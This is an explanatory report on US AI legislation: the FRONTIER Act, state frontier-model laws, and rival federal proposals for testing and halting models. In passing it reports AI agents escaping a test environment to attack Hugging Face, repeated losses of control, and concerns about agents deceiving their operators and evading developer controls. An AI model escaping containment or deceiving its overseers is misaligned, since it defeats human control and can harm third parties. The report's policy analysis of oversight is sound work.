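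A regulator could also restrict one kind of use of an AI model, as California can with driverless cars. It could order a company to disconnect the model from tools that run commands on live machines but leave it available for writing and research. The company could reconnect the tools once it had demonstrated a repair. This works only where the company controls the running system, as Waymo does with its cars, so it would fail for models with published weights.

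Approved change plans would only partly work for general-purpose models. A developer and a regulator could agree on the twenty break-in tasks and a limit that every update would have to stay within. This would catch an update that made the model more dangerous in a way they had anticipated. But the FDA can rely on a short list of tests for the brain-scan software because that software does one thing, and no short list could cover everything a general-purpose model might do.

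Mistakes are easier to identify and count in driverless cars than in AI models that give advice. Traffic law defined driving mistakes before driverless cars existed, witnesses can see a car pass a stopped school bus, and failures can be counted per mile. An AI model that gives someone dangerous advice usually does so in a private conversation, and there may be no agreed right answer. Requiring 50,000 test conversations before release would establish little, because the next customer might ask for something completely different.

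A state also owns or controls the roads in its territory, so it can easily enforce a permit. It has no similar control over a model that runs on servers in another state. But it licenses hospitals, lenders and insurers, and could require them to show that an AI system works for a particular job before they rely on it. Such a rule would define a specific task for a general-purpose model, which both the DMV and the FDA depend on, but only for uses the state had thought to regulate.

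## The FRONTIER Act: private assessors licensed by the federal government

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let federally licensed private firms decide how well general-purpose AI models must perform, and would require the largest developers to use those firms. No American office currently makes such decisions about these models. The FDA makes a comparable decision about medical software: before it approves a plan for updating the software, it decides how well each new version must perform.

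Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. The bill takes most of its definitions from the state laws on frontier models. Unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, it also provides for an outside assessor who judges whether a company's safeguards are good enough and an official who can stop a model.

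### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their AI spending over the previous three years. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
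| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside firm every year to audit compliance with it; report on risks from internal use; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

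The spending test changes which companies have the heavier duties. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and had $200 million in revenue would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws, which require more than $500 million of revenue in one year. A software company that had $2 billion in revenue last year and has spent $300 million on AI would count as large under the state laws but not under the bill. If the bill displaced the state laws, that company would no longer have to publish a framework or undergo an audit.

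A frontier model is again one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to capable models trained with less computation.

The bill's incident-reporting rule covers more than the states' versions. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. A developer of any size that failed to report could face a fine of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation.

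The bill's yearly audit closely follows Illinois's. The bill goes further than Illinois by requiring the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It does not specify whether these requirements would limit the risk a company may accept or only list the topics its framework must cover.

### California's SB 813 and the group Fathom

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the idea in California before it reached Congress. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Under its original text, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have gained a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The version that Newsom signed makes participation voluntary for developers.

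Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the first federal blueprint for independent verification. The bill would make verification compulsory for very large developers and give legal protection to the assessor instead of the developer. Nobody could sue a licensed organization over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

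Few testing firms could pay for an accident that did a billion dollars of damage, so without some protection from lawsuits, none might apply for a licence. But that protection would prevent victims from successfully suing an assessor that was merely careless, so the government would have to rely on the threat of revoking its licence to keep it careful.

### Getting a licence and a client

An organization would start work in four steps:

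1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary appoints, writes the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law.
2. A firm applies with a plan. It describes its tests and measurements, how it will propose and check repairs, how it will keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence if the firm has shown that it is independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise.
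4. Each very large developer retains a licensed firm. It has until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, or 90 days after it first qualifies as very large, whichever is later.

The bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If the Under Secretary found no applicant good enough, the developers' duty would never begin.

In the July text, the developer chooses its assessor. The bill does not specify who pays, though "retain" implies that the developer does. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids financial ties and fees that depend on the result, but it leaves verification organizations' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which must cover disclosure of funding.

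This choice matters more because there are few clients. A firm that assesses three developers and loses one loses about a third of its assessment business, so it has a strong reason not to annoy any of them. The bill partly offsets this pressure by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a firm's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the firms were independent and whether there were enough of them.

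### What the assessor judges

The developer would have to give its assessor prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the assessor would have to describe any serious restriction in its report.

The assessor would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. If the assessor concluded that new information, new abilities or a change to the model had made an earlier favourable finding wrong, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

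The federal assessor would also judge whether the company's promises were adequate, which an Illinois auditor would not do. In the earlier example of a weak framework, the assessor could say that a limit of fifteen break-ins was far too high.

It would apply a standard the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $20 billion a year and thinks the worst plausible accident would do $2 trillion of damage. The model passes if the yearly chance of that accident is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected damage $2 billion a year, but fails if the chance is 1 in 50, which makes it $40 billion.

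Nobody has a record of such accidents that could show whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, so two competent firms might easily choose different numbers. The standard also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. The same model would pass even at 1 in 50 if its benefits were $60 billion. The bill does not require assessors to put everything in dollars, but they would need some way of comparing medical discoveries or cheaper software with a small chance of mass death. Most experts in testing models have no training in estimating economic benefits.

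Assessors could learn more about deployed systems than the federal government does under its current testing agreements, because they would also judge how the developer monitors risk. In the help-desk example, an assessor could criticise the developer for failing to find out that a customer had connected the model to live machines. The assessor would have no right to enter the hospital or read its logs, because only the developer owes the assessor access.

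### After an adverse finding

The assessor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe the repairs it had made or planned, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a response that included the assessor's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. Federal officials could see the full version and could review redactions that seemed excessive.

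The July text does not expressly require the developer to carry out the repairs. It allows fines for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting what the company has done. A developer could therefore honestly report a partial repair, and have its assessor publicly call the repair inadequate, without automatically facing a penalty. The Under Secretary might close this gap in the licensing rules, which must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

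If the assessor concluded that the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

### The power to stop a model

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even without a referral. The power covers development, internal use and deployment, so it would reach a model already on sale. An order could cover everything or only certain customers, uses or means of access. For example, the secretary could stop a developer from offering a model with tools that run commands on live machines but leave the rest of the service open.

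The secretary would normally begin by issuing a provisional order, based on a preliminary view that the danger was imminent. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the secretary decided there was no time. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence for its order.

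A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. Federal courts in Washington could review final orders, but could hear only constitutional claims against provisional ones. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Even so, the power has limits:

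- An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would not bind strangers who had already downloaded published weights and were running the model independently.
- The secretary can identify only frontier models in an order. A dangerous model below the computing threshold would escape, unless someone had made it by modifying a model named in the order or had later trained it largely on that model's output.
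- The danger must be catastrophic, so the deleted patient records in the earlier hospital example would probably not qualify.

This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration had used it in June 2026, Anthropic would have received a hearing and a public explanation. But the rule covers only restrictions made on that ground, so an administration that wanted to avoid the hearing could use export controls again and say that it was keeping technology from foreign nationals.

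### Which state laws would survive

Under the bill, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents to governments.

The word "new" could cause years of litigation because it might mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, or any obligation beyond what federal law requires. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws. Another post on the site, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reports that the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The bill bans states from enforcing such laws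 as well as adopting them, which supports the sponsors' interpretation but does not settle the matter.

If the sponsors are right, the clause would affect the three states differently:

**California's 15-day incident report** falls within the third area, so the state could no longer require it. Developers would instead report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. California's attorney general could opt in to receive copies, but the Office of Emergency Services, which now collects the reports, could not.

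New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of ownership. The state might keep this requirement, because the names of a company's owners are not information about catastrophic risk. However, the second area includes some registration requirements, so a developer could reasonably argue that New York was running a forbidden register.

**Illinois's yearly audit.** The second area plainly covers this. The federal compliance audit would replace it with something very similar.

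The change could leave a gap between state and federal enforcement because the preemption clause has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first auditors. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California might lose its power to enforce its framework rule that day, and the federal rule might not apply until March 1, 2028.

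States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, including those California used to sue OpenAI. They could also regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy. Colorado's rules for companies that use automated systems to make decisions about people would largely survive.

SB 53's whistleblower protections probably would too, because the bill covers disclosures by developers and doesn't mention disclosures by their staff. California could keep SB 813's voluntary certification but not make it compulsory for catastrophic risks. A state power to shut down a model in an emergency, which Newsom's advisers recommended in November, doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas. A developer would probably argue that it obstructed the federal procedure.

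The act would let states help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in could sue for the federal fines, after notifying the federal government where feasible. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

### The broader draft of June 2026

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, which is a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

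Its preemption clause covered more subjects but for a shorter time. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call quoted a document from Trahan's office that named AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, as one the clause would displace. The clause would also have displaced part of another California law, on marking AI-generated content.

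If a state required developers to limit the electricity they use in training, and also required an outside test of whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, the June draft would probably have blocked both rules for three years. The July bill would allow the electricity rule but block the outside test until Congress changed the law. It would also leave AB 2013 in force, unless California used it to demand information about catastrophic risks.

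Even in June, people disagreed about what would happen to the frontier laws. Roll Call reported that Lori Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" them. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, said the draft would not override them. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office promised to "elevate" the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. That could leave the states' own rules with little effect even if they remained valid.

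### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The bill omits the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that employees would have no way to report a violation of the new rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* also criticised the omission, though its author had admired the June draft. The omission is serious because assessors would depend on company records, and an employee may be the first person able to tell them that the records are wrong.

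In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires companies and assessors to keep reports and the material behind them for five years, but it does not specify which events a developer must log. An assessor examining events from months earlier can therefore read only what the company chose to record.

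The second LessWrong post objected that the bill barely describes the office that would run the system. A single line in the definitions creates the position of Under Secretary. That person would have 180 days to write the main rules and would receive many reports. The only fee in the bill pays for the register of developers, so the licensing work would need other funding.

Supporters of state regulation had opposed the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told the Washington Examiner that states should continue to lead. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. The July text preserves those kinds of law, which addresses much of Haworth's complaint, but it still bars states from adding duties on developers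 in the three listed areas. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, presented the narrower preemption as a result of seven weeks of feedback.

The industry groups NetChoice and TechNet objected that the Illinois audit lacked standards and relied on subjective judgements. Those objections would apply more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, because federally licensed assessors would have to weigh benefits against the risk of catastrophe. To address this, the bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each firm's methods. That would make the firms more consistent if the office had the expertise to recognise a good method.

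The sponsors argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, that a single national standard would be clearer for companies than fifty sets of rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the broader argument that consistent rules support innovation. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that the bill would affect only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, conceded that the bill was imperfect but called it a first step and wanted something that could pass this Congress.

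Subramanyam's reply is the most persuasive of these on timing. But a first federal step that removes state rules is harder to correct than one that adds to them, because states could not respond with stronger audits of their own if the assessors proved weak.

### Trahan's revisions of November 2026

In August, Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

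On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version makes four main changes.

The first makes the federal rules a minimum, so states could require more. Illinois could keep its audit and add a test of the deployed system, and California could make outside assessors mandatory. How much the states could add would depend on the final wording.

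Under the second change, the government would assign evaluators to developers. An evaluator that gave a harsh report would no longer risk losing the client to a more lenient competitor. But officials could use the assignments politically, giving strict evaluators to companies they disfavor and lenient ones to their allies. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators would reduce that risk.

The third change, corrective orders, would let officials go beyond a recommendation before there is an emergency. In the help-desk example, they might order the company to test the model with the command tool and fix any problems it found, months before anyone could call the danger imminent.

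Finally, a new Office of AI Security would give the system an institution to replace a single line in the definitions. The office would still need money and specialists, which the Commerce Department's existing testing office has struggled to keep.

The federal floor would be the hardest change for the bill's Republican sponsors to accept. In his July announcement, Obernolte promised a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and a floor would let the patchwork continue. The sponsors also have little time to agree, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

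## Competing proposals in Congress over who runs the tests

Under the FRONTIER Act, private firms would test AI models and the commerce secretary could block a model. Another federal proposal from 2026 would place government testers inside AI companies, and a third would require officials to prove their case in court before blocking a model.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
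|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | In dispute | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides them |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and outside testers | Undecided | No position reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The government, after convincing a court | Overrides some |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Leaves stronger ones in force |
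| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A federal regulator, by refusing approval | Leaves stronger ones in force |

### Access for the government before release

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed putting the NSA in charge of testing. Developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting the models on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, or $36.5 million a year. The fine would not by itself stop a company from submitting a dangerous model on time and releasing it three weeks later.

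The bill defines a frontier model as a model, or a system combining several, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Because this definition does not depend on computing power, it would cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which the state laws do not cover. But while a developer can count operations before any testing, it might not know whether its model met the bill's definition until someone had measured what the model could do.

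Another bill from Senate Democrats would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to it. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Cruz has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety and wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws".

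A longer period before release would give testers more time, but it would not have helped in the help-desk example, where a customer connected the model to live machines months after release.

Members of Congress have also disagreed about which agency should have access to AI systems for testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

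### The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

Cruz was also negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Sources told Punchbowl News that the three were close to proposing it at the end of July, but that disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems' risks publicly, according to a summary of the Punchbowl report by the market news service Newsquawk. Anthropic also objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", a continuing power to halt a company's activities.

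By September the talks had revived. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes the bill largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. The resignation may have added urgency, but it came in September, so it cannot explain why the senators had nearly agreed in July. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the senators might introduce the bill the following week.

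Reuters then obtained the main terms from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, sets them out:

- developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks;
- the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe;
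- a company could challenge that decision in federal court;
- the federal law would override state AI laws.

Under the state laws, a developer that kept every promise in a weak framework has a good defence. The duty of care in this bill would also require it to show that its precautions were reasonable, and the commerce secretary might be able to demand the proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For example, if a company allowed its model to complete fifteen of twenty break-in tasks, the secretary could ask why fifteen was acceptable.

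The reported terms concern the design and release of models but do not make clear what the government could do about a model already on sale. The "ongoing" power that Anthropic opposed in July might have applied to such models. In September, the senators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

Klobuchar and Cruz also disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz's "independent judges" could be private firms, or at least people outside the agency that decides. The senators had not published any text, so it is hard to tell how much their proposals differed.

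Outside pressure made it harder for Congress to override state laws in exchange for federal testing. On September 16 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Thune and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could add to. A bill that overrode state laws would not have met the last of these requests, however strong its federal standards.

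The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was not yet "bipartisan agreement on that bill." Before the August recess, he had already cancelled a markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it), saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

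### Cantwell's division of the testing

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had no part in those talks. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Indiana Republican Todd Young that would put NIST's AI centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. On October 7 she released her own principles for a law that would make testing mandatory and have NIST write the standards. The state laws let companies choose their own limits, but a law based on her principles would not.

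Government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance with the federal standards. Auditors would therefore have a public standard to work from, which the Illinois act does not provide. "Continuous" testing would presumably extend past release, so these principles could cover deployed systems better than a fixed period of access would. Their coverage would depend on whether testers could see customers' systems as well as the developer's own copy of the model.

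A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. The aide said an outside tester might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators and escape from test environments.

That matches each group's experience, but some dangers would involve both groups' areas of expertise. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a tester who understood deception but not hacking would have seen only part of the problem. Someone would have to combine the two groups' results and decide what they meant.

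The principles do not yet specify who that would be, or who could stop a model. The aide said enforcement would "have to come out during discussions" and might include civil or criminal penalties. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The standards would also have to cover open-source models.

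### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Illinois has the same rule for its auditors.

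Evaluators would not need a licence, so the government would have less control over their quality than under the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The government could block a model's release or the use of a model already released. It would have to show a court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. According to Politico, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The state laws cover more sources of risk, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

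"Imminent" is the hardest part of that legal test to prove. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into eighteen of twenty simulated power stations, but there is no evidence that anyone plans to use it that way. The government's lawyers could easily show that an attack was foreseeable, but they would struggle to show that one was about to happen, and the company could keep selling the model in the meantime. If the law instead set a limit of ten stations, officials could act on the evaluation result alone.

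Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. The second claim depends on how the draft would affect other laws. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its models. If officials could still do that, the draft would give them an additional power, but if its test became the only lawful ground for blocking a model, they would lose a faster method.

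Anthropic's experience in June is also a reason to involve a judge. A secretary who can stop a model without going to court can use that power against a company the president dislikes, and the company may lose months of sales before it wins an appeal. An emergency order lasting a few days, followed by a hearing, would remove much of that danger and still keep the model off sale until the hearing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach, though its provisional orders could last 45 days.

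Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. After safety advocates reacted angrily, the company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws, conceding that it was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Rewriting that part would not change what the government has to prove in court.

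### Government testers inside the companies

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes plans for civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Targeted News Service reported that a discussion draft followed on December 2.

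Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). For an ordinary release, the secretary would therefore not have to wait until a catastrophe was close.

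Testing before internal use would come earlier than the federal review that Trump ordered in June, but perhaps not early enough to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and a company has to run some tests before anyone can judge a model ready to deploy. On-site evaluators might have noticed that the test environment was weak, but only if their job included checking it.

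Once a model was in use, the government would rely mainly on incident reports and the emergency power. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI without showing that anyone there intended the attack. Liability gives developers a reason to keep monitoring their models after release, even when no inspection is due.

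The draft also addresses how fast companies make their models more capable. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or the resources it uses to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal in Congress had addressed the subject directly.

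CAISI would need many more people to do all this. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost $12.5 million a year, assuming $250,000 per evaluator, which is more than the office's current budget of $10 million. Many qualified people could also earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

Most of the act, including the regular tests, would not apply until 18 months after it became law. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but the secretary would not have results from those tests to guide its use during that period.

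Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, released the MONITOR Act around the same time as the SAFE AI draft. It would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organizations doing the testing. The developer of the model that could break into eighteen simulated power stations would have to satisfy the regulator before selling it, instead of waiting for the government to object. California's DMV has put Waymo in the same position over freeway driving. Approval before release would not by itself cover new uses that customers later find for a model.

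Neither bill would displace stronger state laws, nor would Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act. In September the Senate negotiators still planned to override state laws. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will accept federal minimum standards, and she said that the bill "leaves room for Utah" and other states to set their own safeguards.

### What a Democratic Congress can do in 2027

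Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Sponsors of any unfinished bills will have to reintroduce them under different committee chairs. Cantwell is well placed to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, and as chair she could schedule hearings and votes on bills that Cruz would not have taken up.

Committees can also investigate without the president's agreement. They could subpoena the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, the safety evaluations that CAISI stopped publishing, or the logs from OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control. The White House could claim executive privilege over its own documents and contest the subpoenas in court. Companies can't claim that privilege, but Congress would depend on Trump's Justice Department to prosecute one that refused to comply.

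Congress would have to pass a law to require AI developers to submit to testing or to create a new power to block models on safety grounds. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The president must then sign the bill, or two thirds of each house must vote to override his veto, which would take many Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not joined her revised FRONTIER Act.

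Trump has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, but all three leading bills would leave stronger state laws in place. He may object less to outside checks on the companies. In the September accord, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to do so, according to Hashim and colleagues. A compromise might combine mandatory audits with limits on what states can add, much as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did. Democrats could also attach a testing requirement to a bill that Trump badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, because a president cannot veto only part of a bill.

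Until Congress and the president agree on a federal law, states can keep adding requirements. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.

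## States, federal agencies or independent assessors: the arguments compared

The main ways of judging AI systems, and the methods regulators use for cars and medical software, differ on all five questions.

| Arrangement | Who assesses | What | When | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York frontier laws | The developer | Its own models | At release, after substantial changes and after serious incidents | Full, but the state sees only what the developer sends | The attorney general can seek fines |
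| Illinois audit | A firm the developer hires | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Yearly from 2028 | Material the auditor reasonably needs | The attorney general can seek fines |
| Colorado's repealed AI Act | The business using the system | Discrimination in important decisions | Yearly and after substantial changes | The business's own records | The attorney general could have sued |
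| CAISI agreements | Federal testers | Frontier models, some without safeguards | Before release and sometimes afterwards | Whatever the developer agrees to | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Hacking ability | Before release to trusted partners | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None under the order |
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | Outside researchers | The Hugging Face attack | Weeks after the attack | Material OpenAI chose to share | Publication |
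| California's suit against OpenAI | The attorney general and a court | OpenAI's conduct | After the attack | Evidence the court can compel | The court can order changes and penalties |
| California's driverless-car permits | The DMV | Cars and their operators | Before deployment and in use | Company reports and police notices | The DMV can restrict or suspend service |
| FDA plans for updating medical software | The maker, using limits the FDA approved | Each new version | Before each update | The FDA can inspect records | The FDA can refuse a plan |
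| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed private firm | Whether safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The commerce secretary can suspend a model |

AI developers have a lot of control over the assessments already in force. In California and New York they assess their own systems, in Illinois they will choose the auditor, and they can decline to take part in the federal programmes.

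California's DMV is in a stronger position because it gets regular information about driverless cars on the road and can keep them off freeways until the company proves that it has fixed a fault. The Commerce Department comes closest to this for general-purpose models, but its testing office, which can reassess a released model, can't restrict it. The department can restrict models through export controls, but those exist to keep technology from foreigners.

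Colorado's repealed act was unusual in giving the main duties to the businesses that use AI. These businesses often know things about a system in use that its developer doesn't.

### Federal agencies

Some tests require information that the government keeps classified. For example, a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work without knowing the right answer. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee made this argument in October for having national security experts run weapons-related tests. Private firms could employ people with security clearances, but the government would still decide what they could see.

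Experts are also scarce. If three states each hired twenty people to test models for weapons risks, they would compete for the same specialists, and each developer would have to give three teams the same access. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan made a related argument for the FRONTIER Act in July, saying a single national standard would be clearer for companies.

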